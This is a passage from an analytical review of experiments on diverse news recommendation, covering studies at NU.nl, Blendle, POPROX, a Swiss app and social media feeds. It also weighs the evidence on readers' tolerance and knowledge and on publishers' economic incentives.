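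The rewritten headlines did not increase the diversity of what people read. When the software could connect an article to a specific story the reader had opened before, the rewrite raised the odds of a click by about 42%, but it found a suitable connection for only 10% of articles. An early version had linked the death of Virginia Giuffre to a change of leadership at 7-Eleven as stories of "determination". A test reader objected, and the team made the rules stricter. Sun and colleagues note that two 2025 studies by Mattis and colleagues also found that changing how articles are presented had little effect.

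### Why the newsletter trial can't rule out a cost

Sun and colleagues found no significant difference in clicks between the groups and no evidence that balancing the news reduced engagement, but the trial was far too small to rule out a reduction.

Only 67 of the 120 readers clicked on anything, which leaves about 22 per group. In the first group, a recommended article had about a 4% chance of a click. The odds of a click were 1.5 times as high in the second group, with a p-value of 0.36. These two numbers imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 3.6. The data are therefore compatible with balanced newsletters more than tripling the odds of a click, and also with their cutting the odds by more than a third. (The paper gives the same p-value for the third group, whose odds were 1.03 times those of the first. This is probably a misprint, because a difference that tiny would have a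 p-value close to 1 in a trial of this size.)

Taking topics in turn lowered NU.nl's click-through rate by 7.5%. The newsletter trial would have needed more than 200 times as many active readers to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size.

The click analysis could also have missed a negative effect of the balanced newsletter, because the researchers left out the 53 people who never clicked. If the newsletter had put some readers off clicking from the first day, the analysis would have excluded them. The researchers could have checked for this by reporting how many people in each group clicked at least once.

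Its survey results are even less certain. The share of readers who thought a newsletter should offer both international and domestic news fell by about 14% in the first group and stayed the same in the other two. Sun and colleagues suggest that reading balanced news may lead people to value balance. But only 28 people answered any of the surveys, about nine per group, so one changed answer could produce most of that difference.

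A more reliable result is that the second and third groups relied more on their usual topics when choosing what to open. In these groups, each step up in a reader's past interest in a topic raised the odds of a click by 21 to 28% more than in the first group. Readers accepted news from other countries but were pickier about the topic, so a sports fan who gets more world news may just read about foreign sport.

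### Opinion pieces on Blendle

The experiment on Blendle came closer to testing viewpoint diversity. Blendle sold access to articles from many Dutch newspapers and magazines, and had about 60,000 paying customers at the time. Mulder and colleagues chose 2,076 of them who often clicked on recommendations at the end of an article, and split them into two groups of 1,038. *Multiperspectivity in online news* (Mulder, 2020), a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives the details.

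For two weeks in the summer of 2020, the researchers picked two of the editors' five "must reads" on six mornings a week. Below each one, Blendle showed three opinion pieces on the same subject. One group of readers got the pieces most relevant to the article they had just read, while the other got the three that differed most in their framing.

| Result | Most relevant | Most diverse | Significant? |
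|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 100 readers who finished the original article | 31 | 25 | Yes |
| Clicks per 100 such readers, for each recommended piece | 11 | 8.7 | No |
| Share of opened pieces read to the end | 43% | 39% | No |
| Favourites per 100 readers who finished a piece | 22 | 23 | No |

The first two rows are different counts of the same clicks, and both show a fall of about a fifth. The second fall is not significant because individual articles vary more than sets of three. Mulder and colleagues conclude that the two groups behaved much the same, since only one of the four measures differed significantly. That conclusion is too generous, because a publisher would certainly notice losing a fifth of its clicks.

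People were less likely to open a diverse recommendation, but those who did seemed about as happy with it as the other group was with theirs. In the diverse group, pieces with a picture got about three more clicks per 100 readers than pieces without one, and pieces that more people had marked as favourites also did better. Neither was true in the other group. Perhaps readers facing an unfamiliar argument look for other signs that it is worth their time, but the popular pieces may simply have been better.

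However, a dislike of opposing views probably did not cause the whole loss. The diverse lists ignored relevance completely. The researchers chose this extreme setting because earlier tests on Blendle had rarely found differences between groups. In offline tests, it cut the relevance score from 0.58 to 0.27. Of the 24 must-reads, 18 were about the coronavirus, which the researchers defined broadly enough to include both face masks and state aid. Someone who had just finished a column about masks could have received one about subsidies and skipped it because it was irrelevant.

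Repetition may also have contributed. In the offline tests, the diverse method repeatedly chose a few unusual articles, and its most frequent choice appeared two to four times as often as the relevance method's. There were only 52 coronavirus articles to choose from, so some readers may have seen the same recommendation several times.

Mulder also questions whether the score used to check the method measures viewpoint diversity, and writes that it seems closer to topic diversity. The experiment therefore shows that a very diverse list can lose many clicks, but not how much of the loss comes from the viewpoints in it.

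An earlier study, led by Nava Tintarev in 2018, also found a preference for the less diverse option. Fifteen people read an article and then chose between two more on the same topic, one from an ordinary list and one from a list diversified by features such as emotional tone and complexity. About two-thirds chose the ordinary one. Both studies found the same preference, though Mulder and colleagues, who include Tintarev, treat the results as contrasting. The agreement adds little support to either result, because if each of the 15 people had made one choice by tossing a coin, the split would be at least this lopsided about 30% of the time.

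### When diversity is free

The experiments used the word "diversity" for quite different changes:

| Study | What the lists varied | Readers | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verachtert and colleagues | Topics | A quarter of NU.nl's readers | Down 7.5% |
| Verachtert and colleagues | Wording and meaning | Half of NU.nl's readers | No change with TF-IDF, up 2.6% with BERT |
| Sun and colleagues | Domestic and world news | 120, of whom 67 clicked | Too uncertain to say |
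| Kasangu and colleagues | Distance from past interests | 166 | Larger fall with the unfamiliar feed |
| Mulder and colleagues | Framing of opinion pieces | 2,076 | Down by about a fifth |
| Tintarev's 2018 study | Tone, complexity and similar features | 15 | Two-thirds chose the ordinary article |

None of these studies tested a recommender designed to promote people from marginalised groups, and only the last two tried to vary the viewpoint. Heitz and colleagues (2022) did diversify articles by political view, but mainly to see whether this changed readers' own politics. Sun and colleagues cite that study as evidence that people often ignore diverse articles that seem irrelevant or hard to follow.

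There is therefore good evidence that one kind of diversity, replacing near-duplicates with other articles the reader is likely to enjoy, can be increased without reducing clicks or satisfaction. Any publisher whose lists are repetitive should do this, and it may even gain clicks. But this hardly tests normative diversity, because a recommender can do it without ever showing the reader an unwelcome opinion.

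Most of the evidence suggests that departing from a reader's interests reduces clicks. Clicks fell with the unfamiliar feed, with the Blendle lists and when topics were taken in turn, and the losses seem to grow as relevance falls. Showing an article by the refugee charity to a reader who has opened only articles by opponents of the shelter is more like these changes than like the BERT version at NU.nl, so a publisher should expect to lose some clicks by doing it.

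A small change may still reduce clicks only slightly. Suppose a list of five articles gets 100 clicks, 10 of them in last place. If the charity's article takes that place and attracts half as many clicks as the article it replaced, the list loses five clicks, or 5%. If it takes first place, which gets perhaps 35 clicks, the list loses 17 or 18. This assumes that one article doesn't affect clicks on the others, which may be wrong. On the German site, a better fourth article also raised clicks on the rest of the page, so an unpopular one might lower them.

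Fewer clicks also don't necessarily mean that readers are worse off. The Blendle group finished and liked diverse articles at about the usual rate once they had opened them, and the participants with the unfamiliar feed were just as satisfied as the others. A publisher that judged these lists by satisfaction instead of clicks might conclude that they had no drawback.

### Longer tests and subscriptions

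Most of these experiments lasted only a few weeks. NU.nl and Blendle ran theirs for two weeks and POPROX for five. Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020) ran two studies of the recommender at the Dutch newspaper FD, with more than 1,200 users and a combined length of about six weeks. None of the trials at NU.nl, POPROX or Blendle measured whether people subscribed, renewed or cancelled.

A short test can mislead in either direction. Readers may click on unfamiliar articles out of curiosity and then lose interest, or they may ignore a new kind of article for weeks before finding one they like. In the POPROX trial, even the group without the balanced lists moved closer to the agency's mix of domestic and world news over the five weeks. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that one-off studies may overstate what a diverse recommender adds. They also cite research suggesting that diverse news helps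 platforms grow in the long run, but their trial was too short to check this.

The German test ran for nearly six months, but it can't show whether personalisation brings people back. The site randomly chose a version on every visit, so the same person could get the editors' selection one day and the algorithm's the next. If that person stopped coming, nobody could tell which version was responsible. Ekstra Bladet's subscription sales, the outcome publishers care about most, rose by 35%, but the rise followed the introduction of a whole set of recommenders and doesn't show the effect of making their lists more diverse.

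To test whether diversity affects loyalty, a publisher would have to keep each subscriber in the same group for months. If 20% of subscribers normally cancel within a year, a newspaper would need about 25,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 21%. Few newspapers could do that alone, but several with the same owner could pool their subscribers. A smaller publisher could instead track how often people return, which changes sooner than subscriptions do, and stop the test if readers in the diverse group start to return less often.

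## Testing whether diverse news changes readers

A diverse list can keep its readers and still do nothing for democracy. Most of the democratic arguments expect diverse news to affect the people who get it, and this takes four steps. In the shelter example, they are:

1. The recommender shows a reader the refugee charity's article.
2. The reader opens it.
3. The reader understands it and remembers, for instance, that the charity wants ordinary homes.
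4. The reader changes. They might know more about the dispute, become more tolerant of refugees or of people who disagree with them, or go to a council meeting.

Most readers who are shown an article don't finish it, which makes its effect hard to detect. On Blendle, about 9 in 100 readers opened a given piece from the diverse lists that Mulder and colleagues tested, and readers finished 39% of the pieces they opened. At those rates, about 350 of every 10,000 readers would finish the charity's article. If finishing it made someone more tolerant by 0.2 standard deviations (one is roughly the typical gap between a person's score and the average), the average rise among all 10,000 would be only 0.007 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 320,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

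If a study finds no change in readers, any of these steps might therefore have failed. The trials at NU.nl, POPROX and Blendle tested the second step. On the third, Mattis, Heitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Nudges for news recommenders* that people remembered environmental news better when an app displayed it prominently. The fourth step is the hardest to test.

### Marginalised voices and a transgender law

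In *It ain't easy*, Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2024) report the most direct test of whether hearing from marginalised people changes readers. They recruited 715 people and registered the study publicly. Bruns (2024), in *Experimenting with Choice Architectures to Enhance News Diversification*, summarises a talk Mattis gave about the study. Participants in the Netherlands explored articles about a proposed transgender law in a test news app and then voted on the issue.

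The researchers varied two things. The articles contained either little or much activating language, and few, some or many alternative voices. This gave six versions, with about 119 people in each if the groups were equal. The researchers then compared four outcomes:

- support for the policy
- outcome tolerance, or how far people accept a decision they dislike
- tolerance of the outgroup
- political participation.

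*It ain't easy* found that diversity had "at best very small effects" on all four once the analysis accounted for people's backgrounds and existing attitudes. Extreme versions may also have made readers less satisfied. Bruns adds that diversification might have lowered people's opinion of the articles' quality.

This result counts against the hope that a few more minority voices will make readers more tolerant. The articles concerned the minority group's own rights, and people in an experiment probably read more attentively than they usually read the news. If a single session can have a large effect, it should appear in a test like this.

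Smaller effects could still exist. With about 238 people at each level of alternative voices, a simple comparison of two levels has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations, though adjusting for prior attitudes makes the test more sensitive. Positive and negative effects may also have cancelled out, as Bruns notes. If hearing from transgender people made half the readers more tolerant by 0.2 standard deviations and the other half less tolerant by the same amount, the average would not change. The study also lasted one session, so it could not measure the effect of hearing from a group every week for a year.

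This experiment found almost no effect on support for the law. That is reassuring because a publisher that promotes marginalised voices may be accused of steering opinion.

### Five weeks with a Swiss news app

An earlier experiment lasted longer and had a more encouraging result. Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, built an app that combined articles from six Swiss news outlets and hid each article's source. For five weeks, one group got articles close to their own politics, a second got articles from across the political spectrum, and a third got the newest articles first.

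The researchers labelled each article by the average politics of the people who spent more than ten seconds on it, giving triple weight to those who liked it. The label so describes an article's audience more than its argument, though in a check of 100 articles, most had the topics and positions one would expect from their labels.

The first two steps worked. On scales from −1 to 1, the average distance between readers' politics and those of the articles they read was 0.21 in the narrow group, 0.35 in the newest-first group and 0.43 in the diverse group. People in all three groups used the app about equally, for an average of 11 minutes a day.

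At the end of the study, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views" from 1 to 5. Heitz and colleagues report higher tolerance in the diverse group than in the newest-first group, especially among conservatives. The group a participant was in explained about 10% of the variation in tolerance that other factors did not explain, which is a large effect for a news app.

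However, the average reader may have changed much less than this suggests. The published regression coefficients imply:

Effect on tolerance = 1.44 − 2.57 × L

L is 0 for the most conservative reader and 1 for the most liberal. The effect is a rise of 1.44 points at the conservative end, a rise of 0.16 in the middle and a fall of 1.12 at the liberal end. Few readers are likely to be at either extreme, so the exact figures there mean little. But if the pattern is real, the diverse list made some liberal readers less tolerant.

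The evidence for the pattern is also weak. Only 28 people in the diverse group took the final survey. The researchers didn't measure tolerance beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also surveyed only people who had used the app for at least three hours or rated many articles, which left 151 of the original 265. People who disliked the diverse list could have stopped using the app and been excluded from the survey as a result.

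The other results give little evidence that diversity made readers better citizens. The groups did not differ in how they rated their own political knowledge, interest and influence, or in how often they took part in politics. Readers in the diverse group tended to want more news with opposing views, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). Both the diverse and narrow groups had more faith than the newest-first group in journalism's ability to solve society's problems, so diversity is unlikely to be the reason.

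Participants did not notice a difference in diversity between the groups, though they might have noticed it within a single article. In an experiment with 208 Flemish adults, *Does News Diversity Work Among Audiences?* found that people recognised high viewpoint diversity in news content but not low diversity, and that they found articles more credible when the only viewpoint was their own.

### Small parties before a state election

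Heitz, Lischka and others used a similar app before the election in the German state of Lower Saxony on 9 October 2022. Universität Hamburg's *When AI Selects Political News* describes a plan for participants to read news from four regional and two national newspapers for four weeks. One group would see parties in proportion to their support in the polls, another would see all parties equally often, and a third would see the three largest parties disproportionately often. The third group was larger, so that the experiment as a whole would not favour small parties.

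*When Recommender Systems Select Political News* (Lischka, Heitz and colleagues, 2023) summarises results from a news app that gave 78 people more news about small parties and 65 people the news as published. The first group read more about the Greens, the Liberals and other small parties. The groups' political knowledge differed significantly for the Liberals and the far right, and Lischka and colleagues conclude that people know more when they see small-party news. Party preferences did not differ between the groups.

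The groups differed in how many people voted for the Social Democrats, but Lischka and colleagues found that party preferences explained these votes and the app did not. Their analysis included preferences measured after the experiment, which could have hidden any effect the app had on votes by changing those preferences. This is unlikely to matter much, because preferences were similar in both groups. But a test of this size could easily miss a real effect. For a party with about 30% of the vote, the groups would have to differ by around 22 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

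*Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (2023), the full paper on the experiment, also reports that reading intensively about a party can change the direction of people's attitudes towards its issues. But participants chose how much to read, so existing differences between heavy and light readers could partly explain this finding.

The experiment is the best evidence that a diverse news recommender can bring readers to the third step. It also shows that greater visibility helps whoever receives it, since the far right was among the parties that readers learned more about. So a publisher that wants to help powerless groups would need a rule other than promoting small parties.

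### Can opposing views backfire?

Some psychological theories predict that people who encounter opposing views will defend their own and hold them more strongly. If these theories are right, showing the mayor's column to opponents of the shelter would strengthen their opposition.

The best-known evidence for such a backfire is a 2018 experiment by Bail and colleagues. They paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an account that retweeted politicians and commentators from the other side. Republicans became more conservative, while the shift among Democrats was too small to be statistically significant.

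*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts this result with a two-month experiment on Facebook that used news outlets instead. Levy's experiment, published in 2021, randomly assigned people to receive offers to subscribe to liberal or conservative outlets. News from opposing outlets made people slightly less hostile to the other party but did not change their political opinions. Facebook's algorithm also showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from agreeable ones, even when they had subscribed to both, which reduced the diversity the subscriptions were meant to provide.

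Later work has not shown that backfire is a general rule. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found "scarce boomerang effects" even when people were shown extremely partisan news. Bail and colleagues' result may well hold for a daily stream of tweets from political opponents, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a newspaper adds one reported article to a list of five.

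Heitz and colleagues suggest that they may have avoided a backfire because their participants didn't know which kind of list they had. This would be awkward for publishers, who have good ethical reasons to disclose that they promote opposing views. But Heitz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people knew that an automated system was recommending the news and still became more open to opposing messages. A publisher could test whether disclosure causes a backfire by showing the same list with and without a label.

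### Balanced news on YouTube

Social media experiments have had far more participants than those on news apps. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) studied 2,142 frequent YouTube users for a month. For some users, the researchers played videos from verified and politically balanced news channels in the background so that YouTube's algorithm would treat these users as viewers of such news.

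YouTube then recommended more news, and people watched more of it. Both the recommendations and the viewing became less one-sided, particularly for conservatives, and people used YouTube as much as before. But the extra news had no effect on political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs, hostility towards the other party or support for democratic norms. Encouraging the users themselves to watch news, rather than changing the algorithm, had no observable effect.

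This null result rules out large effects. If the researchers had split the 2,142 users into two equal groups, a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations. The study could have missed a much smaller effect.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The longest of these experiments did find a small effect. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) held a competition for feed algorithms that might improve relations between political groups. They tested three winning entries and two algorithms they chose themselves on 9,386 American adults for six months around the 2024 presidential election. A browser extension changed what participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X.

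One of the winners, Add News, is the closest to a news recommender. It inserted posts that matched each user's interests from 95 credible and politically varied news sources, so that up to 15% of the feed was news. Another algorithm moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting or outraged ones down. A third, Challenging Stereotypes, showed posts in which liberals took typically conservative positions or conservatives took typically liberal ones.

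The main outcome was affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other. Across all five algorithms, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap in warmth shrank by 1.5 points, about as much as it has grown in the United States every two and a half years. People became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Add News had the largest effect, at 0.044 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

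Trust in other people also rose slightly, but there was no significant effect on empathy between the parties, well-being or support for political violence. Although feelings towards the other party changed, news knowledge did not measurably improve, even with Add News, which its designers had built for that purpose. This doesn't contradict the German study, because learning the names of a small party's candidates is easier than improving a general news knowledge score.

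Add News also worsened users' reported experiences on the platforms, by 0.068 standard deviations, and Challenging Stereotypes did so by 0.064. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may have upset people, that posts contradicting their assumptions may have been unpleasant, or that the new posts may have displaced ones they valued. These results and the lower satisfaction in the Dutch experiment are reasons for caution about large doses of diversity.

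All five algorithms seemed to reduce polarisation, and Stray and colleagues take this as a sign that many approaches could work. But this agreement is weak evidence because the researchers compared all five with the same control group. If that group became unusually polarised by chance, all five algorithms would appear to reduce polarisation. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey. The study had ten main outcomes, and the main effect was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

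On the other hand, the researchers had registered the outcome in advance, and the people who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed. The result is also similar to earlier ones. Stray and colleagues put the reduction in the warmth gap at 0.96 points in Levy's experiment and 2.1 in a ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and others. Some changes to a feed therefore probably do reduce the gap slightly, but not every change can be relied on to do so. Several experiments run with Meta found no effect on polarisation, including one that showed people less from sources they agreed with.

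### Why the results differ

The experiments varied in almost everything that could matter:

| Experiment | What people got | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *It ain't easy* | More minority voices, more activating language | One session | At best very small effects |
| Bail and colleagues | Tweets from political opponents | One month | Republicans became more conservative |
| Yu and colleagues | Balanced news videos | One month | No change in attitudes |
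| Heitz and colleagues | News from across the spectrum | Five weeks | More tolerance among conservatives |
| Levy | Posts from opposing news outlets | Two months | Slightly less hostility |
| Stray and colleagues, Add News | Posts from varied news outlets | Six months | Slightly less hostility |

The experiments often changed only a little of what people saw. In the Swiss app, the diverse list showed readers news only slightly further from their own politics than the newest-first list did, because ordinary news is already mixed. The American browser extension worked only on computers, so it could not change what people saw on their phones, where they mostly use social media. A newspaper that changes one article in five would probably change its readers' exposure even less.

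A longer experiment does not necessarily have a larger effect. The ten-day experiment on X reduced the gap in warmth more than the six-month Prosocial Ranking Challenge did. Stray and colleagues also cite a review of attempts to reduce hostility, mostly in a single sitting, which found an average improvement of 5.4 points but raised doubts about whether such gains last. Mattis's 2025 thesis, *Nudging News Engagement*, which includes the transgender law experiment, suggests that small effects may compound over time. That is possible, but these experiments don't show it.

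The source and tone of the messages may explain why the Twitter and Facebook studies had opposite results. Politicians often attack the other side, while news outlets mostly report, even when they lean one way. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, moving constructive posts up did not significantly reduce polarisation, but moving constructive posts up and hostile posts down did. The difference between the two versions was not significant, so this is only a hint that hostile posts increase polarisation. That possibility matters for the critical model, in which angry writing is welcome. An angry article by the tenants may be fair to them and still make supporters of the shelter like them less.

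Readers' prior attitudes affect whether they read an article and how they respond to it, so the same article can reassure one reader and annoy another. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a paper on YouTube experiments, points out that many studies force everyone to watch the same video. Such studies measure the video's effect if the whole population watched it, including people who would normally choose entertainment. On a news site, the people who open the charity's article may be those who already sympathise with refugees and whose views have the least room to change.

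Finally, a change in readers can be good for one purpose and bad for another. *Media Diversity Policies for the Public* followed Americans through five surveys during the 2008 presidential campaign. Heavy use of both liberal and conservative media was associated with more political knowledge but less political participation. People who choose to use both may differ in other ways, so the media may not be the cause. If the media are the cause, a deliberative publisher might welcome the gain in knowledge, while a participatory one would worry about the drop in participation.

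### If readers don't change

If a newspaper recommends articles by refugees to every reader for a year, and surveys find no change in readers' tolerance, knowledge or participation, whether it should continue depends on why it recommended them.

If the policy was meant to make readers more tolerant, it has failed, and the newspaper should admit that. Given the evidence so far, increasing tolerance is a weak reason to adopt a diverse recommender. Informing readers is a better reason, but the newspaper should check whether they have learned the specific things it wanted them to know, such as what the charity proposes, because a general news quiz could easily leave those out.

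A third reason is that the council is deciding where refugees will live, so they have a strong claim to be heard by the public in whose name it decides. The newspaper's recommender distributes part of the opportunity to be heard, so the newspaper owes refugees a fair share of it, even if hearing from them does not change readers at all. Similarly, the chair of a public meeting gives each resident three minutes although speeches rarely change votes, and would not take the time away from one group because its speeches had persuaded nobody.

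This argument fits part of the deliberative model, since Vrijenhoek and colleagues say a deliberative recommender should aim for equal representation and also confront readers with new viewpoints. A list can provide equal representation even if the new viewpoints have no effect on readers. Visibility also matters in its own right, because people treat it as a sign of who is important. Universität Hamburg cites research that uses a party's visibility in the news as an indicator of its power, and notes that governing parties are typically more visible.

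One good objection to the argument is that an article nobody opens at the bottom of a list includes refugees but gives them no audience. The newspaper should therefore count how many people open and finish the article, so the first two steps matter even if the fourth never happens. The newspaper can't force people to read the article, but it can give it a decent position and a clear headline.

Being fair to refugees also takes up readers' attention, and readers have claims too. The argument supports giving some space to people whom public debate leaves out, but it doesn't establish how much. The fringe party that wants to deport every refugee could make the same argument for itself. A reasonable reply is that a group's claim is stronger the more a decision affects its members and the fewer other ways they have to be heard. By that standard, refugees have a stronger claim than a party with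 a rich donor and weekly news coverage.

Visibility could hurt the people it is meant to help if it made readers hostile to them. The Dutch experiment is reassuring because it found no sizeable average fall in tolerance, although some readers may have reacted badly. A publisher should also ask the people concerned whether they want this visibility, since some may prefer not to be the subject of a public argument.

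A publisher can state at the start why it wants diverse recommendations and choose a test that matches that reason. This answers sceptics who may suspect that fairness is an excuse brought in after the promised effects on readers failed to appear. A publisher that promises fair visibility should audit who appears in its lists, where they appear and how many people read them, and should not advertise the policy as a cure for polarisation.

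The experiments on news apps and feeds also measured effects mainly on readers in general, but some of the benefit may go to readers from groups that the news excludes. Wuestenenk, van Tubergen and Stark (2025), in *The influence of group membership on online expressions and polarization*, tested how users' group membership affected what they said on a discussion platform. When ethnic minority users saw a discussion among majority users that they disagreed with, they became less likely to give their opinion and more likely to depart from what they thought. Majority users who saw a minority discussion they disagreed with became more likely to speak up. This effect may not carry over to news lists, which are not discussions. If it does, a list in which only the majority speaks could discourage minority readers from giving their opinions, and a survey of the average reader's tolerance would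 not detect this. A publisher could look for the effect by comparing how often minority readers comment or write letters under each version of its recommender, using volunteers who agree to state their background.

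## Getting a diverse recommender paid for and kept running

If a newspaper promises refugees fair visibility, someone has to pay for the labels, the software and any lost clicks for the years it keeps that promise. According to Vrijenhoek, managers put time and money into a diverse recommender either because they expect a sufficient return or because outside pressure compels them. The return depends largely on how the publisher makes money.

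### What advertising rewards

A site funded by advertising earns money each time a reader opens a page, so fewer clicks mean less revenue. Suppose a site gets 50 million page views a month, a tenth of them from recommendations, and earns €10 per thousand views. If a more diverse list cuts clicks on recommendations by 7.5%, as taking topics in turn did at NU.nl, the site loses 375,000 page views a month, or €3,750.

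The real loss may be smaller, because someone who skips a recommendation can open another article on the page. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2010 experiment in which a new algorithm raised clicks on Google News's recommendations by 30% without raising clicks on the site as a whole. The extra clicks had apparently come from the rest of the page, so readers shown a less popular list might click more on other articles there.

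The most-clicked articles don't always bring in the most money, either. Holzleitner and colleagues also report a 2021 study by Iizuka and colleagues on a popular Japanese news app. Low-quality articles often attracted many clicks, but people were less likely to read them to the end. When the researchers limited one group's recommendations to high-quality articles, ads shown to that group got more clicks and led to more sales in every category except dating apps and cars.

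This is a good argument against clickbait, but it doesn't settle the case for minority voices, because the researchers sorted articles by quality, not by who speaks in them. If advertisers avoid stories about asylum seekers, as many avoid stories about war and crime, the refugee charity's article could earn less per view than a football report, however well written.

### What subscriptions reward

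A subscriber pays the same whether they open five articles or fifty, so a subscription site can lose some clicks without losing subscription revenue if its readers stay. In interviews summarised by Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, staff at European quality news organisations described personalisation as a way to build long-term loyalty rather than short-term engagement.

Diversity could increase or reduce subscriber loyalty. A wider range of articles gives subscribers more reasons to stay, but people who pay for a partisan newspaper may leave if it keeps recommending their opponents' views. Newspapers may also see personalisation itself as a threat to their brand. Max van Drunen told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that the Dutch newspaper NRC had at first rejected the "scary algorithmic mess", though it later partly changed its mind.

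A diverse list can pay for itself by preventing so few cancellations that the effect is hard to detect. Suppose the site above also has 50,000 subscribers who each pay €120 a year. Its diverse list costs €45,000 a year in lost advertising, so it breaks even if it keeps 375 subscribers who would otherwise have cancelled, or 0.75% of the total. At the 20% cancellation rate assumed earlier, an experiment would need about 45,000 subscribers in each group to detect that change reliably, and the site has only 50,000.

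A diverse list could therefore earn back its cost, or lose the same amount again, without the publisher finding out. Managers who insist on proof of a return will tend to favour clicks, which they can measure in two weeks. Measuring how often readers come back is a reasonable compromise. In the Google News experiment, people visited the site 14% more often with the new algorithm, even though clicks on the site as a whole did not rise. That algorithm was not designed to show opposing views, but the result shows that return visits can increase without an increase in total clicks.

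Newsrooms can also justify diversity by the money they have already spent on reporting. Gartry (2024) argues that personalisation can help important and varied stories reach more people, and quotes an industry view that the public never discovers much of what publishers produce. If a reporter spends a week with the refugee charity and 200 people read the article, finding another 2,000 readers makes better use of the same salary. But the easiest readers to find are those who already care about refugees. Matching the article to them may satisfy the finance department and fit the liberal model, but it does little to meet the goals of the critical model, under which the majority must read the article.

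Paywalls are a further problem, because a diverse list of articles that only subscribers can open will not inform residents who don't subscribe. Holzleitner and colleagues note that journalists want as many readers as possible, while revenue targets often lead publishers to restrict access.

### A fifth of the score at Aftenposten

Holzleitner and colleagues found that modest personalisation increased both clicks and variety at Norway's Aftenposten, a newspaper with 175,000 online subscribers. Editors place the first four articles on its front page by hand, along with three or four others further down. Software ranks most of the rest.

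Before the test, popularity made up 50% of an article's score, past click-through rate made up 25%, and a measure that combined the article's age with a news value given by journalists made up 25%. The new version reduced these shares to 40%, 20% and 20%, and added collaborative filtering for the other 20%. The newspaper randomly assigned about 58,000 subscribers to one version or the other on their phones for 34 days from the end of November 2023.

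| Measure | Old version | Personalised version |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Articles seen per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Articles opened per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Share of clicks on popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| Unevenness between sections in what readers saw (0 = perfectly even) | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Unevenness between sections in what readers opened | 0.552 | 0.542 |

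The click-through rate rose by almost 15%, mostly because people scrolled past fewer articles to find the ones they wanted. They opened only about 1% more articles. That is a good result for a newspaper whose subscribers value their time, but it could reduce revenue for a site that shows an ad after every few headlines, because readers who scroll less see fewer ads.

The gain in variety was modest and concerned sections of the newspaper, such as culture and sport, not viewpoints. It was measured across each group of readers as a whole, so individual readers may have seen a narrower range than before. Since the old version gave half its weight to popularity, almost any other signal might have spread attention more evenly.

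Aftenposten kept the personalised version, but nobody had yet measured its effect on cancellations. Holzleitner and colleagues say measuring it would take much longer. Their analysis also left out subscribers who opened nothing during the test, and these subscribers are probably among the most likely to cancel.

### What public funding rewards

Publicly funded media don't have to make money from each click. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform Educate Entertain...and Recommend* (2022) points out that public service media have a legal mandate to pursue values such as universality, independence and diversity, while private companies mainly pursue revenue and market share. But public broadcasters have lost much of their audience to private competitors, which puts pressure on them to use recommenders too. A broadcaster with few viewers may struggle to defend its budget, even if its programmes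 are varied.

Vrijenhoek and three co-authors interviewed 12 people at the three Dutch public service organisations between December 2022 and March 2023. Nine of them brought up the difference between public and commercial organisations unprompted. One interviewee at the news organisation accepted that a sensational article would have got more clicks than a serious one, but said the journalists' selection came first. Editors there choose the front page that everyone sees on opening the app, and they can switch off the recommender at any time.

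Yet the news organisation had not built diversity into its recommender. It relied on its journalists to cover a range of events and include several perspectives in each article. This protects even someone who reads only one article from a one-sided account, but it doesn't help a reader whose list contains five balanced articles about football and none about the shelter.

The broadcaster had two goals that can conflict. It wanted viewers to recognise themselves in its programmes and also to learn about people unlike themselves. A series about young Muslims serves the first goal for a young Muslim viewer but the second for most other viewers. Choosing which goal to pursue for each viewer would therefore require information such as the viewer's religion, which a broadcaster should hesitate to collect. Some staff also wanted to favour programmes that had cost a lot to make, so money was still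 a consideration even though the broadcaster was publicly funded.

At the library, one employee said people couldn't find anything of interest through the app's recommender, partly because of how the library organised its data. Another wanted recommendations to compensate for a catalogue dominated by white, male American authors, but a recommender that can't find a suitable book is unlikely to do that well.

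All three organisations were still developing or considering recommenders, so the interviews mostly show what staff hoped for. Public funding makes a diverse recommender easier to justify, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will decide to build one.

### Why business goals win

Commercial publishers can also have good intentions. For *Balancing Needs and Values* (2026), van Es and Nguyen held workshops and interviews with journalists, editors and technical staff at a Dutch online news platform, which Vrijenhoek identifies as part of the publisher DPG Media. Van Es also co-leads a project with DPG Media, *Beyond clicks! Value-driven recommendations*, which lists political neutrality, understandable news and content diversity among the values that matter besides clicks and loyalty.

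Participants thought a recommender could give readers a more balanced overview of the news. But van Es and Nguyen found that the organisation tended to prioritise technical work that served its immediate business goals. They attribute this to practical constraints, not to bad faith or a lack of interest in other values. Some participants also had misconceptions about what recommenders do.

Diversity can end up as the lowest priority even when nobody opposes it. An engineer can show a manager more clicks within a fortnight using data the site already collects. Showing that more tenants and refugees appear in the articles recommended to readers requires new labels, an agreed target and editors' time, and clicks may fall slightly.

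### Four workshops at Ekstra Bladet

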